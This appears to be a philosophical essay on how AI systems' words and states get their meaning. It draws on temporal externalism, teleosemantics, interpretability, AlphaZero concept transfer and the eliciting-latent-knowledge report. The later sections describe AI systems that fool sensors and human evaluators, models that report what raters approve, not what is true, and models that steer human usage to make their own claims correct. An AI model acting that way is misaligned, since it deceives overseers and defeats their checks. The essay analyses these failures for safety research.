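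Many philosophers have therefore settled for a hybrid theory, in which Adam must also intend to name something like a species of animal. His intention rules out mammals and loud things as what the word names, and the causal contact determines which species it names. The drawback is that people must have some correct idea of what they are naming, but Kripke's examples had suggested that they could be badly wrong about it and still refer to it.

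A medical model could run into the same problem. It might find that the patients whom doctors first diagnosed with arthritis all had both an inflamed joint and an underlying process that can also occur in muscle. The doctors would have had causal contact with both. If nothing in their intentions or habits favoured one over the other, the model could know everything about the patients' bodies and still not know whether an inflamed thigh can be arthritis. Either the word has no definite meaning in this case, or something outside the doctors' use of it so far determines its meaning.

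### Later usage and present meaning

Temporal externalists think that later usage can decide what a word meant earlier. *We Live Forwards but Understand Backwards* (Jackman 1999) introduces the idea with a story adapted from the philosopher Mark Wilson. Edwin lives on an isolated island where all birds fly and nothing else does. His people call these creatures "aves". If Edwin first sees an aeroplane in the air, he calls it an ave, and when it lands he concludes that not all aves are alive. If he first sees one on the ground, he says it is not an ave, and when it takes off he concludes that other things can fly too. In the first case he thinks he always meant "flying thing" by "ave", and in the second, "bird".

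Jackman's other example is real. Around 1820 naturalists gave the name "Grant's zebra" to a zebra native to Kenya, and a few years later they named a different-looking one from present-day Zimbabwe "Chapman's zebra". They later found that the two interbreed near the Zambezi and gradually shade into each other. If they had explored the Zambezi first, they would probably have decided that Grant's zebra lived across most of East Africa, and the name would now cover the whole species. Zebras in Kenya have striped feet, unlike those in Zimbabwe, so the sentence "Grant's zebra has striped feet", spoken in 1820, is true given what naturalists went on to do, but would have been false if they had applied the name to the whole species.

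The feet of the zebras in Kenya made the sentence true. According to Jackman, later usage only helped to determine which claim the sentence made, so the naturalists of 1823 did not change a past fact about zebras.

His argument for this is aimed at externalists, who already accept that what other speakers say now, and what earlier speakers said, helps to determine what a word means. They accept this because a speaker takes part in a shared practice that extends through time. It would be arbitrary to end that practice at the moment she speaks, since a minute later that moment will be part of the practice's past. Jackman adds in *Temporal Externalism, Normativity and Use* that people already interpret old texts this way. Seventeenth-century speakers classified platinum as gold because it passed all their tests. If large platinum deposits had been found before chemists could tell the two metals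 apart, people might now count platinum as a type of gold. Yet we take those speakers to have been talking about gold alone.

Not every later change in how a word is used affects what it meant earlier. Jackman uses "equilibrium" for a consistent way of using a word that resolves conflicts among people's beliefs about it. An equilibrium is accessible if it keeps enough of their firmly held beliefs and applications, and no rival keeps significantly more. Edwin's people had two accessible equilibria, so later events could select either. The word "girl" once applied to boys as well, but its present use was not an accessible equilibrium of the old one, so the word changed its meaning and the earlier speakers were not mistaken. Where only one equilibrium is accessible, the meaning is already settled. This is presumably true of ω, the exponent of matrix multiplication, because its definition left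 nothing for later mathematicians to choose.

Later usage may not settle what "planet" used to mean. Astronomers and planetary scientists both have reasons for their classifications, and both can claim to continue earlier usage. Jackman holds that when a community splits this way, neither side is entitled to say what its predecessors meant. If such a split has happened here, nobody can now say whether people who called Pluto a planet in 1990 were right.

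### Knowing what one means

One objection is that speakers would not know what they mean, because they don't know how people will use their words in future. Jackman answers that every kind of externalism has this problem. Burge's patient had no special knowledge of how doctors used "arthritis", and speakers in 1750 did not know the chemistry of water. If they still knew, in some ordinary sense, what they were thinking, then Edwin did too.

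This is a fair reply to followers of Burge and Putnam, though it gives nobody else a reason to accept the view. Even for them, the cases differ in practice, because Burge's patient could ask his doctor, while Edwin has nobody to ask. If the future is open, Edwin's meaning is not yet settled at all. Someone training a medical model today would be in Edwin's position. She can find out how doctors now use "arthritis", but not how they will use it after they discover the muscle process, and she has to decide now whether to mark the model's answer as correct.

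She might do better to leave it unmarked. On Jackman's view the answer is unsettled, which is different from the word having no definite meaning, since later usage may still give it one. A rival theory, from the philosopher Hartry Field, supports a similar choice. Field would say that before the aeroplanes came, "ave" referred partly to birds and partly to flying things. A sentence is then true if it is true on both readings, false if it is false on both, and otherwise neither. "Some aves are tasty" is true, while "all aves lay eggs" is neither. Jackman prefers his own theory because it implies that Edwin talks about the same things throughout, but he concedes that there may be no conclusive reason to choose it.

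### A chain of delegates

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, describe a procedure with a similar structure, although it concerns values, not meanings. Their paper is mainly about training a model to report facts that people cannot check. In an appendix, they consider how people could use such a model to choose between actions whose distant consequences people cannot evaluate. To judge whether some alien form of life matters morally, for example, people may need concepts that nobody has yet.

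They suggest that people should evaluate only what they already understand and leave the rest to wiser successors. A person asks the model about various people she might become by tomorrow, depending on what the model does. She checks simple things, such as whether each of them is safe and has eaten, and picks as her delegate the one whose judgement she would most like to rely on, though she may pick somebody else entirely. The model then predicts whom that delegate would pick, whom the next one would pick, and so on for many steps. Finally, it chooses an action by predicting how much the last delegate would like it.

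Christiano and colleagues expect the model to do well enough if it keeps people safe and preserves their options until they work out what they want. The model need not predict the last delegate's opinions in any detail.

In both cases, people who know more later on set the standard for something said or done now. But Jackman's standard is what speakers actually do later, while the delegates are people the model predicts, most of whom may never exist. The two also treat gradual error differently. If every delegate makes a slightly bad choice, the chain can end in a result the first person would have hated. Christiano and colleagues accept this risk because people already run it, since their choices each day shape who they will be the next. Jackman's equilibria have to be accessible from the original usage, however many steps come between. If a word drifts further than that, its meaning has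 changed, and the new usage has no bearing on whether the first speakers were right.

### When the model shapes later usage

If later usage helps to determine what a model's words mean now, a model with enough influence over that usage might make its own answers correct. The philosophers Mark Lance and John Hawthorne described something like this before language models existed. Jackman retells their idea with two groups of aliens, either of which might have visited Earth in 1600. One group would translate "gold" as gold, and the other as gold or platinum. Whichever group arrived first would talk and trade with people using its translation, and human usage would develop to fit, making that translation correct.

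A medical model could do the same. Suppose it reports that a patient has arthritis in the thigh, and doctors disagree. But most doctors learn from the model, and thirty years later the textbooks define arthritis as a condition that can occur in the thigh. A temporal externalist might then have to say that the model was right all along, partly because people copied it.

By changing how people use a word, the model can change which patients a sentence about the drug is about, but it cannot make a useless drug work. The new use also has to be an equilibrium that was accessible when the model spoke. If the model taught everyone to use "arthritis" for broken legs, the word would have a new meaning, but the model's old reports would still be false.

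A further limit is that only changes people make for good reasons can show what a word meant before. Jackman (2005), in *Temporal Externalism, Deference, and Our Ordinary Linguistic Practice*, is replying to the philosopher Jessica Brown. She objected that the taxonomists of 1820 would not have cared about a linguist's forecast that people would one day apply "Grant's zebra" more widely, and would have taken it as a sign that the word's meaning was going to change. Jackman agrees, but says that linguists forecast the wrong sort of change. "Zipper" was once a brand name, and it became the general word because people forgot there had ever been another. Nobody had a reason to think the old use was mistaken. People stopped calling whales fish, by contrast, because they had learned something about whales. Jackman says that if he found out that in three years scientists would no longer classify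 some substance as a protein, he would suspect that it was not a protein now.

By this standard, a model's usage gains no support if doctors adopt it merely because they hear it every day or because a bad argument persuaded them. Jackman requires that the reasons really support the change, not just that people think they do. But doctors who cannot follow the model's argument may be unable to tell a discovery from mere persuasion.

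Even unanimous later usage can be wrong. The philosopher Gary Ebbs objects that temporal externalism erases the difference between what people will believe and what is true. Jackman replies that a word's meaning is whatever best fits all of its past, present and future use, and that any part of this use may be mistaken. If people define gold by a chemical test but never test some lumps of platinum, the lumps are not gold, even if everyone calls them gold forever. Likewise, if future textbooks define arthritis by an underlying process, and that process never occurred in the patient's thigh, the model's report was false no matter how many doctors repeated it.

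These replies deal with models that spread errors, but not with a model that uses only true statements and good arguments and chooses the order in which people hear them. The naturalists' use of "Grant's zebra" depended on which part of Africa they explored first, and they would have had good reasons for their usage either way. Similarly, a model that decides which studies doctors read first might lead them to either definition of arthritis. Jackman does not regard this kind of influence as illegitimate, and he accepts that the aliens' translation would have been correct.

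Christiano and colleagues are more worried about influence of this kind, because somebody could use it to corrupt the chain of delegates. They imagine a brilliant marketer who wants the world to contain more paperclips and designs a ten-second advertisement. A person sees it, and five years later she decides to devote her life to making paperclips. She can review her reasoning and find nothing wrong with it. But she might have seen many other advertisements instead, and beforehand she would not have cared which. In nearly all of those possible futures, she thinks paperclips are a waste of time. So they propose to judge outcomes by what she would conclude on average across futures that look equally good to her now. They would also have people evaluate possible futures from outside, so that a model could not get a better evaluation by manipulating the people in them.

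They say that much work remains before anyone knows whether this is viable, and that averaging can give the wrong result. Suppose that people slowly go mad in most atmospheres other than the one they evolved in. Sane futures would then be unusual, and the average would favour madness. They would therefore let the model give more weight to conditions close to those that people are adapted to.

One could apply the same test to words, though it would mean giving up Jackman's view that only the actual future counts. For the model that reported arthritis in the thigh, the question is how doctors would have come to use the word if the model had not made its report, or had shown them the evidence in a different order. If they would nearly always have ended up including the thigh, the model was probably right, and its influence had little to do with their agreement. If they would have done so only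 under the model's influence, their agreement is no evidence that it was right. And if they might easily have either included the thigh or excluded it, then the meaning of "arthritis" was not yet settled at the time of the report, and the model would have done better to describe the inflammation and let the doctors decide what to call it.

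## The view that the model's states answer to its own training and use

Some philosophers think that the content of a system's internal state depends on what training shaped the state to do, or on how the system now uses it. On this view, two models that produce the same sentence about arthritis could represent different things, because training shaped one to track the disease and the other to track what people write about it.

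### What a state is for

Teleosemantics is the view that a state represents whatever it has the function of tracking. The idea of function comes from biology. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but its function is to pump, because pumping is what helped animals with hearts survive. Cappelen and Dever explain in *Making AI Intelligible* (2021) that teleosemanticists treat representations like any other biological feature. Some cells in the visual cortex fire when an edge appears in view. They represent edges because natural selection favoured animals whose cells did this.

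The theory includes history mainly to explain error. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) that smoke carries information about fire but cannot be wrong about it. A cell whose function is to detect edges can be wrong, because it fails at that function if it fires when there is no edge. They think philosophers of cognitive science now largely agree that content depends on both such information and a history of selection or learning, though theories differ in how much weight they give each.

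During training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts a network's weights, the numbers that govern its processing, to reduce a measure of error called the loss. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), treat this process as the counterpart of evolution. On their view, the function of a particular configuration of weights depends on its role in reducing the loss. So if training preserved a state because it carried information about rashes, the state represents rashes.

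Teleosemantics has an awkward result for creatures without a history. Donald Davidson imagined Swampman, a molecule-for-molecule copy of a human being who comes into existence by chance. Nothing selected Swampman's states for anything, so the theory seems to imply that he has no thoughts, although he talks and acts just like a person. A trained network differs from Swampman because its training explains why it has the states it has.

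### Words or rashes

Butlin used function to distinguish chatbots from bare language models before he turned to how people share concepts. His argument starts from what a whole system is supposed to do. Some of the system's parts have the function of carrying information because that information helps the system do its job. One can therefore infer what those parts probably represent from the information the system would need to do its job well.

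A medical chatbot's job is to reach a likely diagnosis and recommend what to do. It most plausibly does this by building up a picture of the user during the conversation, for example that he has a red patch of skin on his calf and lives in the tropics. How good the chatbot's advice is tends to depend on how accurate this picture is. So the picture represents skin and rashes, even though the chatbot receives only text.

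GPT-3's task was to continue a text in a probable way. This seems to require only information about words, such as which have appeared and which tend to follow them. Butlin concluded that GPT-3 could represent the word "rash" but not rashes.

One objection is that GPT-3 knew things about the world, since it correctly answered 64.3% of the questions in a trivia test. Butlin replied that a system can name Richard I as the king before John merely because sentences like "John succeeded Richard I" are common. He preferred this explanation partly because one would expect GPT-3 to repeat common misconceptions too. He also did not think it mattered that people use GPT-3 to answer questions, because he counted only functions that shaped a thing while people were making or modifying it. Opening paint tins with a screwdriver, for example, does not change what screwdrivers are for.

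A system's job may not determine what its states represent. Suppose a long case report ends with the words "the diagnosis was". The best way to predict the next word may be to work out which disease fits the findings, in which case a state that tracks the disease will reduce the loss. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models build internal models of this kind, for example of the positions on a game board, because these help them predict what comes next. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, also suggests that predicting words as well as possible may require generally true beliefs about the world. Similarly, some states in an animal's brain represent food and predators, even though everything in the brain may ultimately serve survival and reproduction.

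Coelho Mollo and Millière support this with a thought experiment. They imagine implants that record everything millions of people see, hear and do, and a network that learns to predict the next few seconds of a recording. Like a language model, the network would only predict the next item in a sequence and would have no direct access to the things in the recordings. But it is hard to believe that the network could represent only recordings.

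Grindrod still finds it difficult to identify a function directed at the world in pre-training, the stage at which a model learns to predict text. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) gives a reason for doubt, which is that pre-training changes the weights according to the probability of a word given the words before it. This training also rewards matching the writers' mistakes, so a state that tracks the disease helps the model predict text only where the writers got the disease right.

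### True or merely approved

After pre-training, developers usually train a model further with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which changes its weights so that it becomes more likely to give the kinds of answers that people rate highly. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* argues that this stage differs from pre-training because raters reject answers for being bad, not for being improbable. A model could thereby acquire the task of giving true answers. Coelho Mollo and Millière, according to Grindrod, likewise suggest that this training requires a model to bring its outputs into line with the world, which could give the model a function directed at the world.

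Raters can only reward what they believe to be true. A model might have an internal state that is active whenever it is about to endorse a claim, and that training strengthened because people liked the resulting answers. One could call this the model's "true" state. Its function might be to track which claims are true or which claims the raters approve of.

Philosophers have discussed a simpler version of this problem. Frogs catch flies with the help of cells that respond to small, dark, moving things. If every small, dark, flying thing around the pond was a fly, a fly detector and a detector of small, dark, flying things would have helped the frog's ancestors equally. Fodor objected that natural selection then gives no reason to say the cells represent flies in particular.

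During training, the true answer and the approved answer sometimes differ, whereas the small dark things around the pond are all flies. Suppose the raters judge 1,000 medical answers and are mistaken about 50 of the questions. A state that tracked the truth perfectly would lead to an approved answer 950 times, while one that tracked the raters' opinions would do so every time. Training would therefore reward the second state more, which seems to favour the reading on which the state means "approved". On that reading, a model that rightly contradicted every rheumatologist would be making a mistake by the standard of its own training, like an edge-detecting cell that fires when there is no edge.

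The reply is that this confuses the reward with whatever earned it. Hearts became common because animals that had them left more offspring, but a heart's function is to pump blood, because that is how it helped those animals reproduce. Approval plays the same part in training that offspring play in evolution. If the state earned approval by keeping the model's answers in line with the facts, then its function is to track the facts, and it performed that function without a reward in the other 50 cases. A frog's cells would still represent flies if a few of the flies were poisonous. Chalmers gives a brief version of this reply to people who deny that language models have beliefs because the models do not value truth. He says that feedback training rewards true answers, though imperfectly.

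The reply seems right about functions, but it leaves open how the state actually led to answers the raters approved. A model can learn what its raters tend to believe, whereas a frog's cells cannot learn anything similar about its future offspring. On the 950 questions that the raters judged correctly, two models could give the same answers and get the same marks, one because it tracked the disease and the other because it tracked medical opinion. Only their answers to the other 50 questions, or their inner workings, could reveal the difference. A single model might do both, with a state that tracks the disease and a later process that adjusts the answer to suit the raters. Its answers to the 50 questions would then be wrong even though it had represented the facts correctly.

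The timing of the training also matters. If the "true" state formed during pre-training, it may first have helped the model predict careful writers' text, and only later helped it please raters. Similarly, biologists think feathers kept dinosaurs warm before any dinosaur flew, and feathers can now serve both purposes. Teleosemantics needs a rule for whether a state keeps its old content when it acquires a new use, and the answer may depend on how much the later training changed the state.

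The source of the reward may also matter. If a program such as Lean checks a model's proofs, the model earns no reward for tracking mathematicians' opinions. "True" and "approved" then differ only if the checker has a fault or the formal statement doesn't match the original question.

### What a speaker would revise

Other philosophers look to what speakers are disposed to do rather than how they acquired those dispositions. Daniel Cohnitz and Jussi Haukioja defend such a view, which they call dispositionalist meta-internalism, in *Foundations for Metasemantics* (2025). According to New Books Network's summary, a speaker's internal dispositions determine whether externalism or internalism best explains her use of a term. These include her dispositions to apply the term and to revise how she applies it when she learns something new.

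The meaning of a word could then depend on other speakers when one person uses it but not when another does. Burge's patient gave up his claim as soon as the doctor corrected him, which suggests that what he meant by "arthritis" depended on medical usage. Another patient might have said that he calls any bad ache "arthritis" and does not care what doctors call it. On this view, that reaction would be a reason to think that what he meant by the word did not depend on medical usage.

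Cappelen and Dever agree that the standard arguments for externalism would fail for a language whose speakers ignored the history of names and did not defer to experts. Eklund, in *AI and Alien Languages*, thinks this may overstate the point. A speaker's dispositions might determine which of her words have the same meaning, but perhaps none of her words would mean anything unless she stood in the right relations to her surroundings. Her dispositions would then determine only what kind of externalism was true of her words.

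If the dispositional view extends to models, a researcher could apply Butlin's test for deference by telling a model that rheumatologists use "arthritis" only for joints and seeing whether it withdraws its claim about arthritis in the thigh. She could also tell the model, without mentioning medical usage, that the inflammation in the thigh has a different cause from the disease in the joints. If the model withdrew the claim only when told about the rheumatologists' usage, it would be deferring to them about the word. If it withdrew the claim only when told about the cause, it would be using the word for the disease, whatever the experts called it.

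In practice, the results might be hard to interpret. A model may withdraw a claim when one user objects and repeat it in the next conversation. If it gives way to anyone who objects, including people who know less than it does, it is not deferring to experts. Developers can also train a model to accept corrections more readily or to resist them. On the dispositional view, such training could change what the model's word "arthritis" answers to, even if the model learned no new facts about the disease or the word.

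### Solving for what a network believes

Chalmers asks more generally what would justify attributing propositional attitudes to a network. These are attitudes such as belief, desire or a degree of confidence, directed at a proposition such as that it is hot outside. He takes up a problem from the philosopher David Lewis, who asked in 1974 how someone who knew all the physical facts about a man called Karl could work out what Karl believes, desires and means. For a network, one would start from its structure, weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history, and from relevant facts about its surroundings. Researchers cannot get complete information about a person's brain, but they can come close for an AI system.

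They have no complete theory for deriving attitudes from these facts. Chalmers calls the study of such theories psychosemantics, and says that most of them rely on information, use or both. Something in a network carries information about cats if it is typically active when the network receives pictures of cats. Its use is what it causes. If strengthening it makes the system talk about cats or look for them, that is further evidence that it represents cats. Theories based on information seem to work well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as democracy. Theories based on use do better with those concepts, but often leave several interpretations open.

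On Chalmers's account, a system can have what he calls generalized propositional attitudes without having a mind. A thermostat, for example, plausibly represents that the temperature is 60 degrees and has the goal that it be 70, even if it has no beliefs or desires in the ordinary sense. Researchers can therefore ask what a model represents without first settling whether it thinks.

How the model uses a state may help to decide whether the state means "true" or "approved". Suppose the model also runs a laboratory, and relies on the state to choose experiments that will succeed only if certain claims are correct. This use makes sense if the state concerns the facts. If the state affects only the wording of answers that people will rate, there is less reason to think that it concerns anything beyond the ratings.

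Information is harder to apply to claims that nobody can check. To train a probe, a program that reads a proposition off a network's activity, researchers have to know when the proposition is true. Chalmers notes that this is possible for a simple board game but much harder in realistic cases. When a model knows more than the experts, nobody can compare its state with the truth in exactly the cases where expert opinion differs from the truth.

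Externalism complicates the project too, because what a network represents may depend on its environment. Chalmers suggests either including the environment in the starting facts or settling for what he calls narrow content, which depends only on the system's internal states. An interpreter could write "the clear liquid around here" instead of "water" and lose little explanatory power. For "arthritis", the replacement might be "the condition that doctors call 'arthritis'". That would bring doctors back into the state's content, even though the model might have represented the disease in some other way.

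Chalmers's long-term aim is thought logging, in which a second system would list a network's attitudes while the network runs. His sample log for a chess program records the goal of winning, a confidence of 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move. Lewis required such entries to use a sentence in Karl's language or our own. Chalmers thinks some of a system's propositions may have no sentence in either language, so people would need new notation to record them, perhaps imperfectly.

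### Content that no human word expresses

In Cappelen and Dever's example of alien content, a system looks for the cause of falling lifespans and finds a factor that people have no word for. It reports the factor in some hospital patients, a flock of migratory birds and a recent high-pressure system. The factor might just be an undiscovered disease, which people would only need to name. But it might also cut across categories like "disease" and "violence", and then people would struggle even to say what sort of thing they were looking for. Theories based on function or use can explain how the system represents this factor even though no teacher had a word for it, because tracking the factor helps the system predict deaths.

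People would at least know that the system was sorting things into a category. Cappelen and Dever also imagine a map-making system that is free to redesign its own methods. It mixes spatial, temporal and political relations, and gives its symbols meanings that depend on the whole map, until nobody recognises the results as maps. Similarly, a text system's sentences might look like English but lack truth conditions, and might express constraints on probabilities instead.

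Eklund thinks the lifespan example is much less alien than these. He compares it to "grue", a word invented by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Something is grue if it is green and someone observes it before a certain future time, or if it is blue and nobody observes it before then. The category is odd, but "grue" works just like "green" grammatically and logically. People might find the lifespan factor too strange to learn in practice, but a sentence applying it to a flock of birds would still have a familiar form.

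Eklund uses "alien" only for differences in structure. A language would be alien if its sentences had parts quite unlike names and predicates, or if none of its sentences had truth conditions. He believes such languages are possible, mainly because he finds the arguments against them unconvincing. But he warns that a language can look strange without being alien. A community could use "mortal senile wise" to mean that something is mortal, senile and wise, which is an ordinary thought. Conversely, if a network processes language very differently from people, its sentences might look like English but have a different underlying structure. Eklund offers this only as speculation, and grants that a general learning system could just as well learn English with its actual structure.

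### Bridging and integration

Translation needs a human expression with the same content, so it fails for alien content. Cappelen and Dever propose two other ways to deal with such content, which they call bridging and integration. In bridging, people look for human content that corresponds closely enough to the system's. For example, a description of a painting captures only part of what the painting represents. Similarly, "I am in pain" does not mean the same as "ouch", because it reports the pain that "ouch" expresses, but someone who treated them as equivalent would still understand a good deal.

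In the lifespan example, health officials could approximate the factor by describing it as something like an infection that spreads in hot weather. This might be good enough for a public warning. But where the factor differed from this description, the officials would look in the wrong places and might not notice.

Integration means that people acquire the system's content and make it part of their own language. They can stipulate, as with "gloobish", that a word means whatever the system detects, but Cappelen and Dever consider this too easy. Someone who knows no Greek could equally stipulate that "iliadic" means whatever the opening words of the *Iliad* mean. She could then use the word in a sentence, but she would know no more about the poem than if she had quoted the Greek. For real integration, her word would have to take on the content itself, as "arthritis" does when a patient uses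 it.

Cappelen and Dever worry that people may not be able to acquire meanings from a machine by deferring in this way. Deferring to someone may involve respecting her and thinking that she knows more about the subject, but an AI system may not be a sensible object of respect and may not know anything. They also doubt that human deference is the right way to acquire the meanings of every language. It may help to fix meanings in human languages, but meanings in a machine's language might depend on something else. If they depend on causal interactions among the language's users, people could perhaps acquire them by interacting with the system for a while. If they depend on conventions of trust and truthfulness, people may be unable to acquire them, because the system may be unable to take part in conventions.

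The worry about respect is probably the less serious of the two. Cappelen and Deutsch's patient who regards all experts as part of a machinery of repression can still talk about arthritis, and a person could presumably learn a category from a device without admiring it. The other worry is harder to answer because it depends on what gives the system's expressions their meaning. Cappelen and Dever suggest finding out by asking what role contents play, such as explaining a system's behaviour or helping to assess how well it does its job. This would rule out the suggestion that the position of a pet rock's quartz crystals means that it is snowing, since their position plays no such role. If people and machines share no such role, Cappelen and Dever would look for something more abstract that they do share, and so on without limit. Eklund objects that meaning is unlikely to rest on an endless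 series of further facts. He prefers a single general theory that covers every language, with more specific theories for particular ones.

### AlphaZero and the grandmasters

Chess provides a real test of whether people can learn what a machine knows. Google DeepMind's program AlphaZero became stronger than any human player by playing against itself, without studying human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* nevertheless reports that researchers could accurately recover many human chess concepts from its internal activity.

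Other concepts in chess networks may be less familiar. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues studied a different network that plays at grandmaster level in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025). They detected human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but only 50% to 65% in its deeper ones. They describe the deeper layers as drifting towards "alien representations". Low accuracy could also mean that these layers encode human concepts in a form that the test did not detect.

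Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched for concepts that AlphaZero has and human players lack. Before it moves, AlphaZero explores many possible continuations of the game. The researchers took the continuation it judged best and compared it with worse ones. At each step t they recorded the activity of one layer of the network as a vector, written z⁺ for the best continuation and z⁻ for a worse one. They then looked for another vector, v, that satisfied

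v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t)

at every step. The product v · z measures how strongly the concept is present, so the condition requires it to be at least as strong in the best continuation as in the worse one. For plans that work by avoiding something, they reversed the inequality. Many vectors can satisfy these conditions, and they chose the one whose entries had the smallest total size, ignoring minus signs. This tends to leave most entries at zero and so removes irrelevant information.

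The researchers kept a concept only if another AI system, with no prior knowledge of it, could learn it from examples and then play similar positions better. The study's 2023 preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, reports that this test eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They also required the concept to contain information found in AlphaZero's games but not in human ones, which eliminated 27.1% of the rest and left fewer than 2% of the original candidates.

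There was separate evidence that AlphaZero's games contained something new. The researchers fed 17,184 positions into the network and counted the independent directions in which its internal activity varied. In two of the late layers, the count was higher for positions from AlphaZero's games than for positions from grandmasters' games. At the input, the count was higher for the grandmasters' positions, so a greater variety of positions on the board could not explain the difference.

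In one of the resulting puzzles, White's queen and rooks are well placed to attack a weakened king. Most players would continue the attack by capturing with a rook. AlphaZero instead moved its queen back to the first rank to start regrouping on the other side of the board, and this slow plan was the only one that kept White's advantage. The researchers found it hard to name such concepts without oversimplifying them, but roughly described this one as piece manoeuvres that span the board.

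Four top grandmasters, including former and current world champions, took part in the final test. Each tried to solve puzzles based on the concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves in examples of the same concepts, and then tried new puzzles. All four found AlphaZero's moves more often after studying the examples. Their comments also suggested that they understood and appreciated its plans.

The rough description of the queen manoeuvre was a form of bridging, while the lesson was closer to integration. The grandmasters learned to pick out cases from examples, although nobody could define what the cases had in common. This is good evidence that experts can learn something from a machine that they had no words for, but weaker evidence that they acquired AlphaZero's own concepts. The study had only four players and all of them had the lesson, so it could not show how much they would have improved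 through practice alone. A player might also have found more of AlphaZero's moves by learning a simpler rule, such as "consider retreating before attacking".

The concepts were not alien in Eklund's sense either. Schut and colleagues say many of them combined familiar chess ideas in ways that went against traditional principles. The test on another AI system had also removed concepts that were too hard to pass on. Many of the candidates that failed may have been meaningless, but some may have been useful to AlphaZero and impossible to teach by this method.

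Chess players can also check a machine's advice by playing out the plan and seeing who wins. A health department could use the same teaching method for the factor behind the falling lifespans, showing its staff the patients, birds and weather the system had picked out. If they then sorted new cases as the system did, they would probably have learned its category. To find out whether the system was right about the cause, they would still have to reduce the factor somewhere and see whether people there lived longer.

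## Human predictors and direct reporters

People can see that a chess plan was bad when it loses the game, but other bad plans can have results that look good to everyone watching. The report on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) by Christiano and colleagues is about the second kind of plan. They wrote it at the Alignment Research Center, which works on theoretical problems in AI safety.

### The vault and the diamond

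The running example is a vault that protects a diamond. The vault has sensors and machinery for stopping thieves, but the machinery is too complicated for a person to operate, so an AI system operates it. The system's core is a predictor, a model that takes the video so far from a camera in the vault and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge how good the predicted videos look, a second model learns to imitate their judgements, and the system searches for actions whose predicted video this second model rates highly.

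A video can appear to show the diamond in place after it has been stolen. Some sequence of actions might let a thief take the diamond and leave a copy, or make the camera keep showing the diamond after it is gone. The search would rate that sequence as highly as one that stopped the thief. People could install more cameras, but Christiano and colleagues worry that a capable enough system would find plans that fooled those too.

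If the predictor predicts that a thief will tamper with the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond, it must represent the tampering somewhere. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider attaching a second part, the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They would train the reporter on scenes simple enough for people to be sure of the answer. They hope it would then also answer correctly about scenes that people cannot judge.

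They count a wrong answer as a failure only if the question is about something concrete that people already understand, the answer is plainly wrong, and the model knows better. The model probably knows better if it correctly predicts the visible effects of an event while denying that the event happened. A reporter fails, for example, if it says the diamond is safe when the predictor expects the camera to show a diamond only because a thief will leave a convincing copy. Borderline uses of a word, such as "arthritis" for an inflamed thigh, do not count as failures.

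### Two ways to compute an answer

To work out what a reporter might learn, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor reasons with a Bayes net, which is a diagram of variables joined by arrows. Each variable stands for a feature of the situation, such as whether the diamond is in the room or what voltage a wire carries. An arrow from one variable to another means that the second depends on the first, and the net gives the probability of each value of the second for each value of the first. The predictor can then use the values of some variables to calculate probabilities for the rest. A real network would be much messier, but they argue that a good training method should at least work in this simple case.

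In their example, people and the predictor both reason with Bayes nets, but the nets have different variables. A person's net might have a variable for the diamond's location, with the values "inside the vault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor's might instead have a variable for every point in space, whose value is whatever is at that point.

A direct reporter translates between the two nets. It takes the probabilities the predictor has already calculated, finds the points where the diamond is, works out which of the human options they fall under, and sets the human variable to that option. It then reads the answer off that variable, as a person would.

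A human predictor takes only the actions and the video from the predictor, including the predicted part of the video. It uses the human Bayes net to calculate what a person who saw all this would conclude, and answers with that conclusion.

*Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches* gives a formula for each procedure, where q is the question and ω (omega) is the video:

HumanAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, P(s | O(s) = ω))

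IntendedAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, c(P′(s′ | O′(s′) = ω)))

In the first line, s is a possible history of the world as people would describe it, and O(s) is the video that this history would produce. P gives the probability that people assign to each history, so P(s | O(s) = ω) is what they would believe after watching the video ω. The primed symbols are the model's counterparts, and together they give the model's probabilities after the same video. The function c translates these into human terms. "Answer", which is the same function in both lines, turns a picture of the world in human terms into a reply, so it represents what the question means to people.

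### A tie in training

Suppose, with invented figures, that the vault carries out a long sequence of actions and the camera then shows the diamond on its pedestal. People think that a thief succeeds in 100 of every 1,000 such sequences, and that the camera would still show a diamond after only one of those thefts but in all 900 other cases. They therefore expect one theft among the 901 cases where the camera shows a diamond, and put the chance of theft at about 0.1%.

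The predictor's net includes a fault in the camera's memory that people don't know about. The predictor calculates that these actions trigger the fault, that a thief gets away with the diamond in 950 cases out of 1,000, and that the camera shows a diamond in all 1,000. If someone asks whether the diamond is still there, the direct reporter answers no and the human predictor answers yes.

Suppose people label 10,000 simpler scenes for training and get every one right. Both reporters match all 10,000 labels, so the labels give no reason to prefer either. In use, the vault then produces 10,000 harder scenes, 300 of which people would misjudge. If the predictor represents them all correctly, the direct reporter answers all 10,000 questions correctly and the human predictor only 9,700. Their answers differ only on the 300 scenes that people would misjudge, where people most need the model's help.

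Mistakes in the labels can break the tie, as with the raters who were wrong about 50 medical questions. Suppose that 2% of the 10,000 training labels are wrong because people always mistake a certain kind of glass copy for the diamond. The human predictor learns this pattern and matches all 10,000 labels. The direct reporter correctly identifies the copies and matches only 9,800, so training favours the human predictor. If the 200 mistakes were random instead, neither reporter could predict them, so both would match 9,800 labels and be tied again.

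Christiano and colleagues estimate that if a direct reporter needs only 10,000 examples to train, training can clearly tolerate an error rate well below one in 10,000. A rate of 2% is 200 times one in 10,000. They suggest that developers could penalise an answer only when a person is confident that another answer is better, and leave doubtful cases out. Developers could also train a second AI system to point out how a label might be wrong, or look for the few labels with an unusually large effect on the reporter and recheck or discard them. Christiano and colleagues find such remedies promising, so they spend most of their effort on the tie that remains when the labels are perfect.

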